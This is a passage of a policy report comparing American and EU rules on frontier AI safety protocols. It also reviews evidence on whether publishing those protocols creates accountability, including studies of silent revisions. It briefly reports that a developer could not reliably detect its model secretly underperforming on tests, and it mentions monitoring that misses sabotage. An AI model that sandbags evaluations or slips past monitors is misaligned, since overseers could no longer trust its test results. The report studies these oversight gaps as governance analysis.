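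California passed two laws on AI auditors in 2026, AB 1405 and SB 813. An April 2025 draft of AB 1405, archived by LegiPlex, would have required a state agency to set up a system for enrolling auditors and a way to report their misconduct. SB 813 began as a proposal for state-approved private bodies that would certify developers' safety practices and give certified developers some protection from lawsuits. A register could help companies find competent auditors and discourage careless ones, but it does not by itself require any company to hire an auditor, and neither does SB 53 as enacted.

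Lawyers disagree about whether the state laws amount to a single system. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard. The second view is more accurate for the protocol, because the ten subjects are the same in each state and one carefully written document could probably satisfy all three laws. The states do differ in administration, with different agencies, deadlines for reporting incidents and registration rules.

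### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties have applied since August 2025. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The requirement to write a safety protocol and give it to the AI Office comes from the Code of Practice rather than the Act. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to do so in 2025.

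Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must find another way to convince the regulator that it meets its duties under the AI Act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. Departing from the Code doesn't automatically lead to a fine, because fines are for breaching the AI Act, but the Commission considers a company's commitments under the Code when it sets the amount.

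Signatories must give the Commission's AI Office their complete, unredacted protocol within five business days of confirming it. They must do the same with each update and include a changelog that explains how and why the protocol changed. They have to publish summaries of their protocols and Model Reports only if and insofar as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

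| | California | New York | Illinois | EU, for signatories to the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; protocols and audits from January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Who writes a protocol | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Same | Same | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| Who receives it | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions; the auditor sees it in full | The AI Office in full; the public gets a summary if necessary |
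| Changes | Public within 30 days, with reasons, if material | Same | Same | To the AI Office within five business days, with a changelog |
| Report on a new model | Public by release | Public by release | Public by release, with machine-readable summaries | To the AI Office, normally by release; public summary if necessary |
| Serious incidents | State agency, 15 days | State agency, 72 hours | State agency and attorney general, 72 hours | AI Office, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
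| Who checks | Attorney general, by suing | Attorney general, by suing; the new office can add reporting rules | Independent auditor every year; attorney general | AI Office, which can demand documents and evaluate models |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The main advantage of Europe's rules is that the Commission can reject a developer's reasoning. If a protocol tolerates too much risk, the Commission can decide that the developer hasn't met its duty to reduce systemic risk, and can ultimately restrict the model or order its withdrawal from the market. California's attorney general has no comparable power over a developer that has followed an inadequate protocol. The disadvantage is that less is published in Europe than in the United States, so Europeans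 have to trust the AI Office to use these powers well, often without seeing the documents it relies on.

The two systems may help each other. When a company publishes its protocol under California law, Europeans can read it too. If the company told the AI Office something different from what it published, European officials could notice, and the discrepancy might lead to questions in both Europe and the United States.

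### Voluntary policies and compliance frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI have each responded to the laws by writing a second document. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy. The compliance framework, as first published, covers cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, and sabotage and loss of control. The July 2026 version of the voluntary policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so someone who read only that better-known document could wrongly conclude that Anthropic had no formal process for them.

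OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, uses three risk tiers and the four categories of risk that every signatory to the European Code must consider: cyberattack, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These categories only partly match those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which tracks AI self-improvement, a risk outside these four. OpenAI removed political persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, shortly before European rules made manipulation a compulsory subject. OpenAI says in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework also includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires.

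Companies have a reasonable case for keeping the two documents separate. A company policy and a statute can define the same term differently, as Anthropic and California do with catastrophic risk. A company may also be more willing to set ambitious goals if it can't be penalized for missing them. Anthropic's lawyers would probably want a shorter Responsible Scaling Policy if every sentence were enforceable. The drawback is that a developer can make its boldest promises in the document that attracts attention and limit the one the attorney general will read to promises it can safely make.

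It isn't settled whether the voluntary documents have legal force. SB 53 requires a developer to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", which it defines as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. This definition depends on a document's content, not its title, and it fits the Preparedness Framework and much of the Responsible Scaling Policy well. A company would answer that the act refers to a single framework, that it has published a separate document to meet that requirement, and that it describes its other document as voluntary. This seems the more natural reading, but the attorney general could argue that a company can't escape a duty by relabelling the document that governs its decisions. That argument would be stronger against OpenAI, which calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

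For GPT-6 Astra, it would have mattered which document SB 53 treats as OpenAI's framework. If the law binds OpenAI to its Preparedness Framework, failing to halt development of a Critical model when the framework requires it could be a violation that carries a penalty. If the law binds OpenAI only to its Frontier Governance Framework, the same failure would merely break a voluntary promise, unless that framework contains an equivalent rule. The 30-day rule raises the same problem, because a company may not have to justify weakening a policy that the law doesn't treat as its framework.

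SB 53's ban on false statements applies regardless of which document a company is legally required to follow. A company that ignored its voluntary policy without saying so might not violate SB 53, but if it then announced that it had followed the policy, it would be making a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

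## Why publication might produce accountability

Legislators who require developers to publish their safety protocols expect a company to take more care when outsiders can read its promises. Publication might have this effect, but only if outsiders can act on what they read.

### Accountability and transparency

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a journalist, a parliament or a court. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wrote the definition for public bodies in the European Union, but it also fits companies.

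People often use "accountability" more loosely. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes accountability as a mechanism, the relationship just described, from accountability as a virtue, a quality people praise in an organisation. A developer with an honest and open chief executive may have the virtue but could lose it when the chief executive leaves. The mechanism is meant to work even on companies that lack the virtue.

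Transparency is something else again. It gives people information, which a forum needs, but it doesn't ensure that any particular forum examines the information.

Suppose a developer in a country with no AI law posts a protocol on its website. The protocol promises that outside experts will test every new model for four weeks before release, but nobody can enforce it. The developer then releases a model after one week of testing. If nobody asks about the other three weeks, the developer has been transparent about its rules but hasn't had to account for breaking them. The same is largely true if a reporter asks but the press office ignores the question and nothing more happens.

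But a company can be accountable without a law. Bovens counts informal consequences, such as damage to a reputation, and accepts that one body may expose misconduct while another punishes it. An ombudsman, for example, can criticise an agency and leave parliament to act. If a parliamentary committee questioned the chief executive about the missing weeks and a large customer then cancelled its contract, the developer would have been accountable under a document that no court could enforce. Bovens argues that the possibility of a sanction, even if nobody imposes one, makes "the difference between non-committal provision of information and being held to account".

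Bovens also treats accountability as retrospective, meaning that the actor explains what it has already done. A safety protocol mostly describes what a developer will do, so it gives a forum a standard for judging the developer. But the forum also needs an account of what the developer did, such as a system card or a risk report.

### The argument in five premises

The case for publication as a source of accountability depends on five premises:

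1. Readers can tell what the developer has promised.
2. They can see when the promise changes.
3. They can learn whether the developer kept it.
4. Someone with power over the developer acts on a breach.
5. The developer expects this to cost enough that it makes different decisions.

A promise of four weeks' outside testing could fail to bind the developer in three ways. If the protocol promised only "appropriate" outside testing, one week might count, and nobody could show a breach. If the wording was exact but the developer could quietly change "four weeks" to "one week" on the day of release, readers who checked would find that it had followed its rules. If readers had both versions but no record of the testing, they could not tell whether the developer had done what it promised.

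If an employee leaks the dates of the tests and no prosecutor, customer, investor or colleague acts on them, the developer learns that it can break its promises without consequences. If somebody does act, but the cost to the developer is small compared with the profit from an early launch, it has a financial reason to break its promises again.

The deterrent shrinks quickly when neither discovery nor a customer response is certain. Suppose a developer would lose $100 million if its customers acted on a breach. It estimates a 40% chance that outsiders would discover the breach and a 25% chance that customers would then act. The expected cost is 0.4 × 0.25 × $100 million, or $10 million. If breaking the promise lets the developer launch three weeks early, and that is worth $30 million, it expects to gain by breaking it. Doubling the chance of discovery raises the expected cost to $20 million,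 which is still less than the value of launching early. If the promise is too vague for anyone to establish a breach, the expected cost is zero.

Publication may still do some good. Engineers may follow a written rule out of professional pride, and rivals can copy a good safeguard. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. These benefits could justify requiring publication, but they don't make developers accountable to anyone.

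### Publicity about mines, workplaces and restaurants

There are too few frontier developers, and their safety protocols are too new, for a convincing statistical study of how publishing the protocols affects developers. But researchers have studied other industries in which the government suddenly made safety information easier to find.

In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a section of the Dodd-Frank financial reform act that required companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their mines' safety violations in their financial reports. These records were already public on the federal mine safety agency's website, but few people looked there. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016)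 used the new requirement to isolate the effect of showing more people the same facts.

After the law, citations for safety violations fell by 11% more at mines belonging to the 151 companies under the new duty than at mines whose owners were exempt, and injuries fell by 13% more. Comparing the changes in the two groups removes the effect of anything that affected all mines equally. The extra safety lowered labour productivity by about 0.9%.

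Some of the pressure seems to have come from investors. When a company filed a notice that inspectors had found an imminent danger, its share price fell by 0.41% on average. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much after such a filing as they did when the order appeared only on the agency's website.

The disaster itself could have put more pressure on large listed companies than on private ones, which would exaggerate the effect. Christensen and colleagues found that the two groups had followed similar trends before 2010 and had reacted alike to an earlier mine safety law that also came after fatal accidents. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

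*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) studied a different kind of publicity, the press releases that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces, began issuing in 2009. OSHA issued them about any workplace whose penalties exceeded a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. A workplace with a $39,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $41,000 penalty, but where the cutoff was $40,000, only the second got a press release. Johnson could therefore compare what happened around each.

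The publicity changed the behaviour of other employers. *Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, reports 73% fewer violations at similar workplaces within about three miles. One press release prevented as many violations as 210 inspections. Johnson's 2017 draft of the study put the number of inspections at 40 or more, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

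The improvement appeared only where unions were strong. Johnson concludes that employers feared their workers would use the information to demand, for example, safer conditions or higher pay. Where workers had little bargaining power, the same kind of press release had no measurable effect, because the people who cared about the violation could read about it but had too little power over the employer.

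The best-known and most disputed study of this kind is Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, which examined restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles County. In 1998, soon after a television programme showed filthy restaurant kitchens, the county introduced grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows. Inspectors had scored the restaurants for years, but customers rarely saw the scores. The study found that a restaurant's score had no effect on its revenue before the cards, but that afterwards a restaurant earned 5% more with an A than with a B. It also found that inspection scores rose by about 5% and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%.

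Later research casts doubt on the last figure. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) extended the hospital data from five years to 26 in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before the cards were introduced, so admissions were already falling. The original method also showed the same apparent effect in neighbouring counties that had not introduced cards. Jin and Leslie (2019) defend their conclusion in a reply, but accept that the fall in Los Angeles was not statistically significant compared with the rest of southern California.

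Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the revenue and inspection results, but the dispute over the hospital data indirectly weakens the inspection result. Jin and Leslie recognised that scores might have risen because inspectors became more generous once a bad grade could hurt a business, and they used the hospital data to argue against this. Without those data, it is harder to tell whether restaurants became cleaner or inspectors became more lenient.

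Johnson's draft also cites a 2008 study by Bennear and Olmstead, on disclosing drinking-water quality, as evidence that firms improve when the public learns how they perform. Most households can't switch to another water supplier, so any pressure has to come mainly from complaints, local politics and regulators. Pressure on AI developers may also have to come mainly from these sources.

### Whether the same conditions hold for AI

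| Premise | Mines, workplaces and restaurants | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Readers can tell what is required | Government writes the standard, and a grade or citation sums up the result | Each developer writes its own |
| Readers can see changes | The standard changes in public, for every firm at once | In the three states, developers publish material changes within 30 days |
| Readers can learn whether the firm complied | Government inspectors check | Mostly from the developer's own reports, until audits begin in Illinois |
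| Someone with power acts | Regulators issue penalties; workers, investors or diners may also respond | Attorneys general can sue; staff, investors or customers may also respond |
| The cost changes decisions | Improvements in most of the measured outcomes, though some are disputed | Not yet known |

Disclosures by AI developers differ from mine-safety records and restaurant hygiene grades mainly in who establishes the facts. Federal law requires inspectors to visit underground mines at least four times a year, and investors reacted when an official found that a company had broken a rule it had not written. A developer writes its own safety protocol, much as a restaurant might post its own kitchen manual in the window. A system card is closer to a hygiene grade, but the developer awards it to itself. Professional inspectors may mark more generously when a grade affects revenue, and a developer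 under pressure to launch has a stronger temptation to do so.

The people who respond are also different. Diners protect themselves by avoiding a dirty restaurant, but someone who might die in an AI-assisted pandemic may never have bought anything from the developer, and the developer's customers may prefer the most capable model. The developer's investors are more like the mine investors, but a sanction that is small relative to the developer's revenue gives them little reason to worry.

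Employees could be the best substitute for the unions in Johnson's study. Leading AI researchers are scarce and can easily find other jobs, so a company has reason to fear losing them over a broken promise. But many employees own shares in the company and would lose money if it delayed a product. The workers in Johnson's study were also protecting their own health, which is a more reliable motive than concern about a risk to society.

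### The California Report's case for "trust but verify"

The experts whom Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 published their advice in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). SB 53 adopts much of the report's reasoning. The legislators' statement that greater transparency can advance accountability, competition and public trust follows one of the report's principles almost word for word, but it omits the principle's closing phrase, "as part of a trust-but-verify approach".

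One argument for trusting developers but verifying what they say is that they know most about their own models but can hide the dangers they find. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while the companies paid for campaigns to cast doubt on it. ExxonMobil's scientists predicted global warming with reasonable accuracy while the company publicly called such forecasts speculative. The first warning on American cigarette packets, in 1966, said only that smoking "may be hazardous". The companies had lobbied for this line instead of something stronger, so they could comply with the disclosure law while telling smokers far less than they knew.

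Bommasani and colleagues conclude that transparency is necessary but insufficient, and recommend adding outside evaluators, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents. Outside evaluators can find dangers that a developer has missed, since no company fully understands a technology that is changing quickly. Whistleblowers needed more protection because many existing laws cover only people who report illegal acts, and releasing a model in breach of a company's own safety policy was often legal. SB 53 made it illegal for the largest developers to depart from their published frameworks.

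The group also expects publication to start a "race to the top". If developers disclose their safety measures and outsiders verify them, a company that cuts corners will stand out. This is plausible, but the evidence for it in the report is thin. The tobacco and oil cases show that concealment did great damage, but not that a duty to publish would have prevented it. Bommasani and colleagues admit that the effects of transparency are often hard to measure, and caution that AI companies may not share those industries' motives.

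The group's starting point, that companies left much undisclosed, was better documented. In the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose, 14 major companies averaged 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about how they reduce them. The group therefore thought that companies could publish more with little harm to security or trade secrets.

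### Disclosures that nobody reads

Law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider have called mandated disclosure a "spectacular failure" (quoted by Ho and colleagues). Most people don't read loan terms or privacy policies, and those who try often can't use what they find. A safety protocol of several dozen pages, full of terms such as "elicitation" and "residual risk", won't have many more readers.

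Unlike a consumer warning, which fails if consumers ignore it, a published safety protocol may work if a few experts read it and tell others what matters. The mine agency, for example, published its records on a website that ranked about 54,500th among American sites by traffic, and the information had little effect on investors until companies put it in documents that financial professionals already read. Something similar could happen if insurers, large customers or investors started asking about breaches of safety protocols.

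This reply depends on having enough independent experts, and there are not many. One contributor to the Carnegie report has since moved to OpenAI and another to California's Office of Emergency Services. A third, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the California Report, has joined Anthropic. Such moves may improve the companies and the state office, but they leave fewer qualified people to judge a developer from outside.

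Disclosure can also do harm when people do use it. Ho and colleagues cite research finding that report cards for heart surgery made patients worse off overall because of how hospitals selected them. A hospital can improve its figures by avoiding the sickest people. Similarly, a developer whose reputation depended on published test results could choose tests that its models were likely to pass.

### Seeing without knowing

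*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) argues that looking inside a complicated system doesn't necessarily tell anyone how it behaves or give them the power to change it. A frontier model is an extreme case, because its developer could publish all of its billions of parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and a reader still couldn't look up whether it would help somebody make a weapon. Even with full access to Astra, OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect the model secretly underperforming on tests.

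To hold a company accountable, an outsider mainly needs to understand its conduct. An auditor who doesn't know how a model works could still check dates and contracts to find out whether outside experts had four weeks of access to it. Similarly, a judge can decide that a surgeon skipped a required check without being able to perform the operation.

Nobody can check a developer's promise about results, such as reducing a risk to an acceptable level, without judging the model and its safeguards. Publication is therefore likely to hold companies to their procedures more firmly than to safe outcomes. A company could run every test on its list, publish every score and still release a dangerous model because the tests missed the danger. Outside evaluators who can design their own tests reduce this problem, but they face the same gaps in the science.

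### Promises that shrink

The publication laws may also encourage developers to promise less. California can penalise a company for skipping tests it promised, but not a competitor that promised none. A careful lawyer would therefore advise a company whose protocol promises four weeks of outside testing to revise it next year to promise outside testing only "where appropriate".

Larger fines would not solve this, because although they would make it more expensive to break a specific promise, they would also give developers more reason not to make one. Mine owners can't avoid fines this way, because the government decides what counts as a violation. If mines had written their own safety rules, some of the fall in citations after 2010 might have come from changes to the rules.

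This objection is harder to answer than the other two because it applies most to the promises that outsiders can check most easily. Anthropic's and OpenAI's separate compliance documents are consistent with it, though both companies have other reasons for keeping them. But customers and independent raters may prefer a company that makes clear commitments, and developers sometimes want to show governments that they can be trusted without stricter laws. The maximum penalty is also only $1 million, so a company with billions in revenue has fairly weak legal reasons either to be vague or to keep its promises.

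Governments could limit the damage by setting a minimum for what a protocol must promise. New York's requirement for detail is a small step in this direction. A legal duty to allow outside testing would go further, because it would apply even if a developer had not promised it.

### Public posting and confidential filing

A government could avoid some of these problems by having developers send their protocols to a regulator in confidence, including details they would never publish. Suppose a developer discovers that its monitoring misses a particular kind of sabotage. A precise description would help an attacker, so the developer could say publicly only that its monitoring has weaknesses. It could still tell the regulator what the weakness is, roughly how often the monitor fails and when it will be fixed.

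Confidential filing can also give the information to someone with the power to act on it. The EU's AI Office receives the full protocol from companies that have signed the Code, and the European Commission can fine a developer or restrict its model, which a researcher who notices a missing test in a public document cannot do. In California, however, the Office of Emergency Services receives developers' confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, while only the attorney general can sue. The summaries would produce accountability only if the office passed on what it learned.

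In a confidential system, few people can tell when the regulator fails. Officials may lack the expertise to question a technical argument, or may hesitate to confront a company that their government sees as a national asset. If the document is public, journalists and rival researchers can notice a problem and ask officials why they have not acted. Bommasani and colleagues accept confidential disclosure for some sensitive information, but think policy should often favour public disclosure because citizens, journalists, academics and campaigners are often the first to identify harm from a technology, and governments have limited resources.

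Research from other industries suggests that publication and government inspection work well together. Mine inspectors already had the safety records and the power to punish companies before 2010, and safety still improved when investors saw the same records. Los Angeles inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years before the scores affected revenue. OSHA and its state counterparts inspected fewer than 1% of the 8 million workplaces under their rules in 2016, so publicity about one case could reach employers who might not see an inspector for decades.

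In each of these cases, the government added publicity to a working system of inspection. California has instead started with public documents, without routine inspections to check them. The studies support publishing what inspectors find, but they don't show how much publication achieves without inspectors.

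## Whether readers can tell what is promised and what has changed

A public protocol can make a developer accountable only if readers understand what it promises and notice when the promise changes. These are the first two of the five premises and the easiest to test, because most of the evidence is in the protocols themselves. The evidence so far is discouraging for both premises.

### SaferAI's scores for twelve protocols

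*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025; revised March 2026) is the most detailed reading of the protocols. It comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, and scores the same twelve protocols as METR's survey against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria come from established practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. One criterion is whether the developer has stated the maximum risk it will accept from each danger.

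A protocol gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50% for moderate detail with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary treatment. Firm promises ("we will") score higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider"). The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions.

| Dimension | What it covers | Median score | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown dangers, and working out how they could cause harm | 16% | 47% |
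| Risk analysis and evaluation | Deciding how much risk is acceptable and setting thresholds | 17% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | Security, safeguards and continued monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who can object, who audits and what the company discloses | 20% | 75% |

Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a developer would score 51% if it adopted the best provision any company had for each criterion.

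The 51% weakens the excuse that firmer promises are impossible, because each provision counted in it had already been published by at least one company. But 24 of the 65 top scores came from companies other than the five that Stelling and colleagues treat as leaders in model capability, and a company with a weaker model gives up less by promising to be careful with it.

The figure is also probably a little low. OpenAI alone scores 28% on risk analysis, the same as the score given for combining every company's best provisions, yet other companies score higher than OpenAI on some of the risk analysis criteria. For example, G42 gets 90% for describing how secure a dangerous model must be, compared with OpenAI's 10%, so combining the two companies' provisions should give more than 28%.

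None of these scores measures how safely a company behaves. A developer with excellent internal practice and a thin document would score badly, while one that set its thresholds far too high could score well, because the criteria cover whether a process exists, not how good it is. The benchmark is also deliberately demanding. SaferAI helped G42 write its protocol, which came third, and Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. Several governance scores differ by three or four points between the study's results and its discussion, so the one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is not meaningful.

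The findings on thresholds are more useful than the totals for a reader who wants to know what a company has promised. Every developer scored below 25% on defining, in terms an outsider could verify, how much risk it will accept. OpenAI, for example, puts figures on severe harm but doesn't state what probability of such harm it would tolerate. No company scored above 10% on setting a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of jailbreak attempts that may succeed.

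### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute graded safety protocols as one of the six domains in its Summer 2026 index. Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The four companies without a published protocol got a D- (Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud) or an F (DeepSeek and Mistral).

The institute's staff gathered the evidence, and a panel of seven outside experts supplied the grades:

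- Stuart Russell, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj and David Krueger, who are academic AI researchers;
- Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford;
- Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing;
- Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation.

Each expert graded only the domains within their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades and kept individual ones confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the panel disagreed.

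Like SaferAI, the reviewers found that thresholds are rarely quantitative, so the public is unsure what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. They judged xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because its protocol doesn't establish who makes the decisions or who oversees them.

This agreement is weaker support than it seems. The institute used SaferAI's indicators for this domain and drew on its evidence, so only the grading was separate. The grades also reflect more than the documents, since Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got some credit for having safety teams. The two assessments rank Google DeepMind and Meta in opposite orders, though by small margins. But anyone can check the finding about thresholds by looking for numbers in the protocols.

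### A vague promise and a precise one

Google DeepMind wrote in version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, that its safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". Suppose that six months after a release, users find a jailbreak that defeats the model's main safeguard, and Google DeepMind doesn't update its safety case. An outsider couldn't conclude that the company had broken its protocol, because "may" permits it to do nothing and the company decides what is necessary. It would be just as meaningless to say that the company had kept its word, since no conduct would count as a breach.

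The previous version was firmer. It said that the safety case "will be updated through red-teaming and revisions to our threat models" (red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses). A critic could at least have argued that ignoring a major jailbreak was inconsistent with that statement.

xAI's protocol of December 2025 contained a much more precise promise. Its criterion for releasing a system was "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", the benchmark for lying under pressure. If a researcher ran MASK on a released model and found that it lied 60% of the time, the researcher could conclude that the model failed xAI's own criterion. xAI could dispute how the researcher had run the test, but not what the promise meant. At 45%, the researcher would have to conclude that xAI had kept its promise, lax as it was.

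In June 2026, xAI replaced this number in its protocol with a general statement that it applies acceptance criteria to each risk, with a margin for safety. It published no explanation or list of changes.

### How Zhu measured silent revisions

Stelling and colleagues had noticed similar changes at the two companies that revised their protocols during the study. Google DeepMind, for example, replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". The researchers pointed out that outsiders can't easily tell without an explanation whether a company has learned something or is retreating from its commitments.

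Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured this in *Silent Revision* (2026) by asking how many of a revision's changes a reader could discover from the company's own account of it, such as a changelog or an announcement.

Zhu collected 43 published files of the twelve developers' protocols, nine related documents and every account the companies had given of their revisions. Three known versions could no longer be retrieved. In nine cases, a company had replaced a file without changing its version label. Most of these edits were trivial, such as spelling corrections. But in March 2025 Meta deleted a few words, which narrowed its framework from models that match or exceed the current frontier to only those that exceed it. Both files are labelled 1.1, so two people could cite the same version and disagree about which models it covers.

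Zhu then compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, covering 710 commitments. A commitment here means any statement that the company will, intends to or may follow some practice. The comparison had three steps:

1. Find the matching passage in the new version, and record whether the company kept, strengthened, weakened or removed the commitment or moved it elsewhere. A commitment with no earlier counterpart counts as an addition.
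2. Decide whether the change is material. It is if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who acts, how strongly the company binds itself, what it discloses, or what follows from a result. Changing "will" to "may" is material, while renumbering a section isn't.
3. Check whether the company's account identifies each material change, and classify the change as announced, partly announced or silent.

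Meta announced in its changelog that its response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now promises to do so at least every twelve. It announced this only in part, writing in its changelog that it was "adjusting the update cadence" but not that the interval had become longer. OpenAI replaced a promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" with a looser clause about outside evaluations, and did not mention this in any of the twelve items in its changelog.

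The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account fails to identify. Since a partial announcement could reasonably count either way, Zhu calculated two versions:

- strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes
- lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Anthropic made 86 material changes to its policy between versions 2.2 and 3.0. It announced 28 of them, partly announced 31 and did not announce 27. The share not fully announced was 67% (the strict rate), and the share not announced at all was 31% (the lenient rate).

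Stelling and colleagues cite this same revision as an example of transparency, because Anthropic explained at length why it was withdrawing its pause pledge. Readers of the announcement would have learned about the most important change, but not that Anthropic had also dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, or that its commitments on security audits now remained only in its separate compliance framework.

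Anthropic had begun to scale back the pause pledge sixteen months earlier. In version 2.0, from October 2024, it promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if a model needed stronger safeguards that weren't ready. It kept a narrower promise to pause some training. Zhu found nothing in Anthropic's changelog that identified the change.

### How much change goes unannounced

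For eight of the twelve revisions, the company gave an account of what had changed. Those eight revisions contained 392 material changes. The accounts left out 252 of them (64%) on the strict reading and 118 (30%) on the lenient one.

| Revision | Words in the company's account | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
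| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 4,710 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 14,274 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 1,971 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 863 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 358 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 1,353 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 291 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
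| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 2,139 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |

xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them, so they have no silent revision rate. The headline figure therefore leaves out the company that told its readers least. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71%. The figure also leaves out the best practice, which was Anthropic's publication of a full marked-up comparison for five smaller revisions.

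Longer explanations don't seem to help much. Anthropic used more than 14,000 words to explain version 3.0 and still had a higher strict rate than Google DeepMind, which used 358 words for version 3.1. The number of separate items a company listed predicted a low rate better than the length of its account did. The strict rate was 61% for companies that published a list and 70% for those that wrote only prose, but with eight revisions this difference could easily be chance.

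The rate also depends on whether one counts sentences or sections. If a company spreads one rule over three sentences and changes all three, it can be counted as silent three times. Zhu therefore repeated the calculation by section, treating a section as announced if the account identified any one of the changes in it. With this method, which is generous to companies, the rate fell to 49% of sections on the strict reading and 20% on the lenient one.

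### Whether companies are quieter about weakening their promises

Zhu counted 306 material changes to existing commitments across all twelve revisions. In 230 of them (75%), the company weakened or removed the commitment or moved it out of the protocol's binding text. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers saw the same tendency in the most important promises, finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause.

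The 75% figure for weakenings excludes 173 commitments that companies added, 57 of them in Meta's latest version. With these additions included, weakenings make up about 48% of material changes. The count also gives every commitment equal weight, so dropping a pledge to pause is treated the same as dropping a promise to hold a meeting.

On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%. Companies were therefore about equally likely to leave out weakenings and strengthenings altogether. When they did mention the subject of a change, they were less likely to make the change clear if it weakened the commitment.

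Zhu doesn't infer a motive, and the explanation may be innocent, since the people who write a changelog may simply be proud of the new parts. The test gives a 2% probability of a gap this large arising by chance, but the evidence is a little weaker than that suggests, because the test treats every change as independent and dozens of them come from the same revision and changelog. Zhu avoids relying on this kind of test when comparing lists with prose for that reason. Weakenings went unmentioned more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions, which is better evidence, although OpenAI's revision contained only two strengthenings and Anthropic's version 3.0 only four.

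### How reliable the coding is

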